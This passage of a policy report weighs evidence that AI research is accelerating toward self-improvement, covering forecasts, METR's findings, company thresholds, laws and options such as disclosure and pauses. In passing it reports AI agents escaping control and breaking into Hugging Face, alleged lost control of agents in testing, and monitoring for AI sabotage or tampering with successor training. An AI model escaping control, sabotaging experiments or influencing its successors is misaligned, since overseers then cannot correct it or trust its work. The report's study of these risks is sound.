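None of these measures captures intelligence in general, so they can test whether AI research is accelerating but not whether AI far exceeds human ability in other work.

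### How AI 2027 compares with events

The AI Futures Project made unusually specific predictions in AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened. The table shows some of their comparisons, with a later one from Todd in the last row.

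| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo turned each comparison into a pace. If the scenario has a measure rising by a certain amount in twelve months and the rise actually takes eighteen, the pace is two-thirds of what was predicted. They put the overall pace at roughly 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% that July, when they had more data. A different way of averaging the February results gave 75% or 84%. Even their result for time horizons depended on which predicted trajectory they compared progress with.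 It was 104% of the pace of one central trajectory from their model, but 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

So the scenario was too fast, though by much less than its critics expected. But most of these measures are weak evidence about recursive self-improvement. Revenue could beat every forecast because customers like the product, and AI companies could be worth less than predicted even if the self-improvement loop were strong. The most relevant measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February this was behind the scenario. By the end of 2025, the forecasters' estimate of the speed-up had only reached about the level they originally gave for the scenario's start, which they had since decided was too high.

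In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that the speed-up due to AI was now five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026 or estimates of its usefulness are too rough to grade the scenario with, and probably both, given how far staff surveys and outside estimates had differed that spring.

The scenario's dates are harder to test than its numbers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave several estimates of when AI would become a superhuman coder. Lifland's estimate was 2027 by one method, with an 80% chance of a date between 2025 and 2039, and 2028 by another, with a range from 2025 to beyond 2050. Almost nothing that happens before the middle of the century could count against a range that wide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, said at publication that Kokotajlo's median for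 the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 and that other members' medians were later. It suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Critics who treat 2027 as the team's central forecast are therefore unfair to them, though when a team publishes a vivid fast case, it draws more attention than the caveat.

### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024, a forecast that can be checked against what happens. Eight of them had experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and the other ten were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events in general. Effective compute accounts for both the size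 of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR calls the results only suggestive, since the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027, so the question is still open. METR later found that the pace had doubled, but this doesn't settle the question because the finding covers one company and uses a different measure and a later baseline.

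The pilot is more useful for showing what evidence would change people's minds. When METR asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%, which removed most of the disagreement. Beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, would have given either group little new information, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Cunningham and colleagues report that by mid-2026 models generally beat people on optimisation problems that people had 8 to 40 hours to solve, but did badly at complex debugging. These results are still some way from success at a month of open-ended research, which is about 160 working hours with no fixed target.

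The survey found no agreement between the experts and the superforecasters on harm. It asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Even perfect evidence that AI research was accelerating would therefore leave much of the dispute about catastrophe unresolved.

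### The forecast that failed in three months

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median for full automation of coding three to five years later than in AI 2027, mainly because the team had changed its model of how AI speeds up research, and less because of new evidence. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (They count coding as automated when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) The median moved partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder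 would need from three years to one.

A sceptic can fairly object to that second reason because, if nobody knows what time horizon amounts to full automation, a forecaster can change the threshold after seeing the results. The team saw this weakness too. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite time horizon would be enough, and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecasts became only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

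METR's findings came out less than three months later. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, and without AI would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace, then AI was multiplying it by about 1.7. In the August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive ones.

Before the findings, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Afterwards, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February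 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's figure, and a later date when they also required a slower pace in May. They looked for why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

The size of the revision is somewhat suspicious. The August model gave the speed-up only a 4% chance, so a report that it had happened may have been wrong. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting a figure this high if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance of doing so by mistake if it was not. Someone who fully trusted the August model should have ended up about 17% confident that the speed-up was real. The forecasters moved much further than that, so they must have trusted either METR's estimate more or their own model less. Doubting the model was reasonable, but it was also a reason to put less confidence in the model's earlier forecasts.

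### What errors in both directions show

Most other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd notes that over a thousand AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did so in September 2026. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

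Forecasts for 2025 alone were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents to the same survey predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth yet.

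These failures show that evidence can count against such forecasts. But they are much weaker evidence about the loop itself, because a forecast combines a theory with guesses about the numbers to put into it, and people can blame a failure on the guesses. The shortfall in AI 2027 doesn't refute self-sustaining acceleration, since the scenario put most of the loop's effect in 2027. The surprises in mathematics don't support it either, because a forecaster could have done well by extending the faster trend that began in 2024, without assuming a feedback loop. Todd thinks forecasts made in early 2025 were too slow largely because nobody knew whether that trend would last. Many of his own fell halfway between it and the older, slower trend, and progress then kept to the faster one.

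A theory of the self-improvement loop gains support when it correctly predicts, in advance, something that a simple trend line does not. The August model was built to make such a prediction, but it predicted too little acceleration. This is evidence against the model and, less strongly, against the view that the loop was too weak to matter. It supports people who expected an explosion only if they had said how large the speed-up would be by then.

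### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

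We can't generalize the figure of 20 in 25 to the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on recursive self-improvement, workshops on related subjects, their own contacts and participants' recommendations. People who find the subject silly probably declined more often. The interviewers also defined AI that automates research broadly, as any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They did this to avoid leading participants towards one scenario, but it means that someone worried about capable assistants and someone worried about a closed loop could give the same answer.

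Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons were that releasing it would help competitors and that the chips would be more useful for the company's own research. If they are right, outsiders will be unable to study the best models just as the important tests become possible.

### A test for each claim

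Each of the five claims needs its own test.

| Claim | What to observe | What would count against it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Speed and quality of the same AI research with and without current tools | No difference in a trial whose participants accept working without AI | METR judged in early 2026 that newer tools probably speed developers up |
| Pace speed-up | Rate of progress over several generations of models, allowing for staff and compute | Progress falls back to its old rate while AI does more and more of the research | About twice the old pace at Anthropic, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times; no significant end-to-end acceleration at Google DeepMind in October 2026 |
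| Full automation | Whether AI alone, on the same budget as a human team, can choose the problems and build an equally good successor | Teams that include people keep doing better on whole projects, generation after generation | Not reached; people still direct the most important work |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Strength of the loop, or growth in algorithmic efficiency after staff and compute stop growing | Strength stays below one as models improve, or growth slows once the inputs level off | Roughly 0.4 at Anthropic in late 2026, but too uncertain to exclude one |
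| Intelligence explosion | Generation times, and gains in named abilities other than AI research, once acceleration sustains itself | The acceleration ends, or stays inside AI research, with other abilities still near human level | Not observed |

The last three tests need a time limit, or defenders of the claims can always ask for one more generation of models. For self-sustaining acceleration, a reasonable limit would be three generations in which the loop doesn't get stronger, because each new model is supposed to help more than the one before. The test for an intelligence explosion can't begin until the acceleration does, so for now people can refute only its preconditions. Sceptics should commit to limits too, so someone who says that a shortage of compute will stop the loop should name the speed-up at which it will stop.

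### The data that would sharpen the tests

Burtsev proposes measuring the loop directly with a "recursive reproduction number", like the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

reproduction number = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty.

Suppose an improvement to an AI would make later research 10% more productive if the company could use all of it, but review, testing and training limit the real gain to 60% of that, or 6%. If the same improvement also makes the remaining problems 8% harder, the ratio of the gain to the added difficulty is 0.75, and the benefit shrinks from one cycle to the next. If the ratio is above one, the benefit grows.

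The pace of progress on a benchmark alone can't show whether the reproduction number is above or below one. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, an extra gain grows by at most 20% per cycle and takes nearly two years to double. People can still test the claim by measuring how much a new model helps, how much of its work passes review, how long a cycle takes and how quickly problems get harder. So far nobody has measured all four, and Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative numbers.

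The measurements also have to cover more than one company. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1. Finding that Anthropic's own number is below 1 would therefore not show that the industry's is.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data that would fill in much of this. They want to know the training compute of models released since 2024, how efficient algorithms are at several model sizes, how much compute goes to running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The best evidence would come from experiments. A company could randomly give some teams a newer model and others its predecessor, which would show whether one more index point adds 15% to research. It could also vary the number of researchers and chips each team gets, though this would be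 expensive. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper. If doubling researchers alone would add 10% and doubling both would add 80%, compute is a serious bottleneck. Naam, who doubts that the loop is strong enough, also asks for better data and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider list of fourteen measures, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of research spending goes to compute. Each measure is ambiguous alone. For example, a company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because the company has run out of money. Taken together, the measures are harder to attribute to causes other than automation, especially if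 headcount falls while more compute goes to running AI internally and progress continues.

Several of the fourteen test whether faster progress would lead to harm, which measuring pace alone cannot show. Companies could compare how much AI helps safety teams and capabilities teams, to see whether safety research is falling behind. They could count the faults in AI-written work under different levels of human review. They could also instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of their own systems and see how often their monitoring catches it. If AI helped safety teams as much as capabilities teams and monitoring kept catching the sabotage, that would be real evidence against the threat, even if the pace of progress had doubled.

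Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for redacting most of METR's best evidence. Under the proposal, companies would therefore report them in confidence to governments, which could publish industry totals. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls several of these measures lagging proxies, so even complete figures may confirm a change only after it has happened. It also asks what value should count as too much risk. Anthropic has published figures on productivity and on its ability to oversee its agents, but it has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits. Publishing such figures does not commit a company to slowing down unless it also says in advance which levels would make it do so.

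## Deciding whether the risk is near enough to act on now

Someone who accepts all of these tests may still want governments to wait for the results before acting. People who call recursive self-improvement too remote to guide policy can mean that nothing dangerous will happen soon, that worrying about it takes time and money away from addressing the harms AI already causes, or that nobody can do anything useful until researchers understand it better. They could be wrong about the timing and right about the rest, so each claim needs its own answer.

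### What is still distant

Different parts of the risk arrive at different times. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is enough to strain outside assessment, and METR thinks Anthropic had probably reached that pace by October 2026. Full automation of research is further off. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, in which the company judged that the model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers and engineers. The self-improvement loop was probably also too weak to sustain itself, so sceptics have good evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun.

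That evidence is much less informative about 2028. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends and estimate that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative, but they want policymakers to take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Several of Chan's co-authors work at AI companies. Anthropic says that full self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Other forecasts run past 2050.

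A lawmaker can decide whether to act without picking a date from that range, by asking whether AI could automate research before a government had time to prepare. Preparation can be slow. The EU AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied a year after that. At that pace, a law proposed in December 2026 would enter into force in March 2030, while some forecasters expect fully automated AI research in 2027.

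Waiting until research is fully automated would leave even less time. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation and no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. These assumptions are generous, since bottlenecks are likely and other estimates put the return below one. But if they held, the tenfold acceleration would take less than half as long as it took to pass the AI Act.

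Governments can move much faster than that in an emergency, though only with the powers, staff and information they already have. So the claim that nothing will happen soon is a poor reason to put off preparations that take years, although it does justify not treating an explosion as under way.

### Whether it crowds out present harms

A legislature that spends a session debating a limit on self-improving AI has less time for AI-assisted fraud or chatbots that harm children. Inspectors and research grants are limited too. The size of this trade-off depends on the policy. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, which is too little to seriously hold back other work.

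Some measures, such as a duty to report on risks, also help with both kinds of harm. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk from automated research. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap before. A duty to report gives a company a reason to look for such faults in its existing safeguards.

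Loss of control over AI agents has also already caused harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents. The state's Attorney General says the company admitted losing control of them more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported only 27 cases. If that is true, stricter reporting rules would help people now, whether or not AI ever designs its own successor.

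The objection is more persuasive against drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, allowing only a few approved companies to build advanced models might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would concentrate wealth and power in those companies, which people already worry about.

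### Whether anyone knows enough to act

A rule can easily go wrong when people write it before they understand its subject. For example, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, set a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and it clarified the definition in version 3.1.

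These meanings are very different. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity raises the overall pace by only about 20%, while doubling the pace takes about a ninefold increase in productivity. Anthropic's staff already said AI made them twice as productive in the month the policy came out, but Anthropic did not say it had met the other version of the threshold until November. A company can fix such an ambiguity with a minor update, but a legislature might need years, during which the companies it regulates would argue for the reading that suited them.

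But waiting won't produce all the missing knowledge, because much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, as Chan and colleagues point out. For example, outsiders won't learn how AI companies divide their research compute unless someone requires or persuades the companies to tell them. This ignorance is therefore a reason to adopt disclosure rules soon, while delaying rules that depend on what the companies disclose.

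Chan and colleagues also propose making preparations and activating them only as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. A government might train inspectors and write an emergency plan now, then use them only if progress accelerates. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to decide what evidence should activate the plan. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depends on how it builds the index, so a legal trigger set at a twofold speed-up would go off under some reasonable methods but not others.

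### The costs of acting too early and too late

Acting early can delay the benefits of AI, including new medicines, and can give governments powers they misuse. Chan and colleagues, who support action, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. An early rule may also aim at the wrong target and give people a false sense of safety.

One risk of waiting for evidence is that it arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show that AI progress has sped up, the research behind those scores has already happened. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US financial regulator describe this problem unusually frankly. In the three versions Zinner compared, the company warned on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and added a week later that this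 had already happened. If a company with all its own data can notice an acceleration late, a regulator waiting for published results will probably notice even later.

Delay also makes good options harder to use. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, and companies may meanwhile lose staff who understand the research well enough to check it. An unprepared government might then have to choose between an abrupt shutdown and no response.

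The right time to act depends on what the action costs. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on inspectors who would halve the damage from an uncontrolled acceleration. If the chance of such an acceleration is 5%, the inspectors are worth paying for if it would do more than $4 billion of damage. Now suppose that delaying AI by a year would also halve the damage but would cost $200 billion. The delay would be worth it only if the damage exceeded $8 trillion. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.5%, these thresholds rise to $40 billion and $80 trillion. The sceptic should still hire the inspectors, because a disaster on the scale of a pandemic would cost far more than $40 billion, but has a strong case against the delay.

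These figures are invented, and the calculation doesn't help anyone who includes human extinction among the possible outcomes, because even a small chance of it would seem to justify almost any sacrifice. For them, the question is whether the delay would halve the danger. If one country slowed down and its rivals did not, the delay might achieve nothing or make things worse.

### What Anthropic's threshold means

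AI companies have written some triggers of their own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. As Zinner explains, one is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubled pace of progress, which has several conditions:

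- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two.
- The comparison uses both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

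On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is going.

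Cotra had gone further a few days earlier, concluding from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable given METR's central estimate, but the range around the estimate is wide enough for someone to disagree.

Counting expected progress makes sense, because a threshold based only on past results would trigger too late. But it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, because they can't see most of Anthropic's reasons. The filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw.

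### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for misalignment, and wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to report flaws through its bug-bounty programmes. Its risk reports must describe its progress, and outside reviewers examine the reports.

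These are sensible responses to the danger that a misaligned model could influence its successors, because they make it harder for a model to tamper with training unnoticed. They do much less to keep safety research and legislation from falling behind, since none of them slows progress. In its filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow.

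According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy made a stronger commitment. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

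There is a serious argument for the change, which is that if the most cautious company stops and the others don't, the others will build the most capable models. But that argument is convenient for a company whose plans depend on going faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a plan to close the research loop, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, the company will let evaluators work inside it but won't slow its own research unless the industry does too. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts the doubled pace with calls by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown. The two are consistent if Amodei wants a slowdown that binds everyone, but for now Anthropic is moving faster than before.

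### METR's dispute with the August report

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on this risk, and both times it agreed with the conclusion but criticised the argument for it. In the February report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR said it would probably disagree if it had only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not automate research in key fields. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance of a large acceleration before full automation.

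By August this omission mattered more. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but according to the blog post about the report, it was noticeably less sure because its best tests had become too easy for its models. A test that a model passes completely can't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so the judgement depended more on the pace of progress, which the company publicly said had not yet doubled.

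METR accepted the low rating but complained that the public version understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", because one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

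The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A reader told only that Anthropic was below the threshold would reasonably have assumed a larger gap. The dispute is mainly about how a sharp threshold makes a borderline case sound safe, and less about whether the company broke a rule.

A low risk rating can also rest on a model's weakness rather than on good safeguards. In their review of the August report's section on misalignment, Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. That reason gets weaker with every new model. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions and changed none of its conclusions.

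### How OpenAI and Google draw the line

OpenAI rates its models' ability to speed up AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached "High" for self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two new models, Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached "High" and Sol did not. According to Way Into AI, Astra is the first released model to reach that rating.

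The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This measures added labour, and even an assistant that doubled each researcher's output would fall far short of doubling the overall pace of progress. "High" is therefore much easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold. The framework's response at that level is stronger security, mainly to prevent theft of the model.

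The next level, "Critical", describes either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But a "Critical" rating does not by itself prevent a model's release. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and released them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has an equivalent level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. The company found no significant acceleration in October 2026, which would put it below that level.

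| Company | What the level measures | Reading in late 2026 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A doubled pace of progress, plausibly due to AI | Met, based on expected progress | More recording, testing and reporting |
| OpenAI, "High" | How much a model helps each researcher | Met by GPT-6.2 Astra | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | No significant acceleration found | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

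The three readings therefore can't show which company is furthest ahead. OpenAI could reach its level while Anthropic, with equally helpful models, was still well below its own. None of these consequences includes a limit on how fast the company may go.

### What the law requires inside companies

GovAI notes that such company policies were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws inherited some of the policies' gaps.

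SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, deals most directly with AI that companies use internally. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, such as a model evading oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law could not have held Anthropic to the pause it dropped.

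New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, similarly makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models that companies use only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether that exclusion covers a model that helps build next year's product.

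Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. Under SB 53, for instance, a company can describe how it manages the risk without revealing what share of its research is done by AI or how fast its algorithms are improving. A state official reading the company's summaries would have trouble noticing if that pace had doubled.

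In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI. The cap would need a careful definition, because people use "self-improving" for anything from AI that helps a little with AI research to a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people.

### What each proposal assumes

The main proposals require very different beliefs about an intelligence explosion.

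| Proposal | What its supporters have to assume | Value if no explosion comes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing how much research AI does | Companies can collect the figures, and governments can keep them confidential | High, because it shows how AI affects jobs, competition and safety |
| Assessment by outsiders | Companies' own accounts may mislead or leave things out | High, because it also finds ordinary faults |
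| Limits on the pace of progress | Someone can measure the pace, and safety work needs the extra time | Low, unless ordinary progress also outruns safety work |
| A pause | The danger is close, and rivals would stop too | Low for the pause itself, but higher for the ability to stop unsafe work |
| General resilience | People outside AI companies can withstand or repair much of the harm | High, because attacks and accidents happen anyway |

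Of the possible responses, disclosure requires the fewest assumptions about how near the risk is. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they oversee the models they use internally, and what has gone wrong. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want these figures, because evidence that AI is doing little to speed up its own development would support their case. The main drawback is that trade secrets could leak. Reporting confidentially to governments would reduce that danger but not eliminate it.

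The case for outside assessment also assumes that companies can't always judge themselves fairly. METR's dispute with Anthropic supports this assumption, and the lawsuit against OpenAI would strongly support it if the allegations prove true. Independent assessors might test a model before a company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare this with the way regulators oversee American nuclear plants and banks. Assessors would need the right to publish more than their conclusions. METR found that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

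The objection that the risk is too distant to act on is still strongest against limits on the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit would address the problem of safety work falling behind more directly than any company threshold does. But nobody has a measure of capability precise enough to enforce it, and a company could delay its public models while it kept improving its internal ones. Until measurement improves, it would be easier to require companies to complete a particular piece of safety work before giving their next model more control over research.

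A pause requires the most confidence that the danger is close and that others would comply, but preparing for one requires much less. Chan and colleagues propose ways to halt particular research jobs in data centres, and tools to check whether companies and countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. They also propose that companies run some evaluations on networks with no internet connection, which might have contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The tools for checking agreements would take years to develop, so it makes sense to start work on them well before anybody knows whether to use them.

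Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. A hospital that can install security fixes quickly is safer whether the attacker uses a model from 2026 or 2030. Chan and colleagues support some of the same measures, such as better medical defences against biological attacks, and also propose war games and emergency plans for extreme AI progress. Resilience is worth funding on almost any forecast. Its limits are clearest for a misaligned model inside an AI company, because securing hospitals doesn't reveal whether that model is influencing the training of its successor. Someone has to be able to look inside the company to find out, and the model may be operating there before anyone outside knows it exists.
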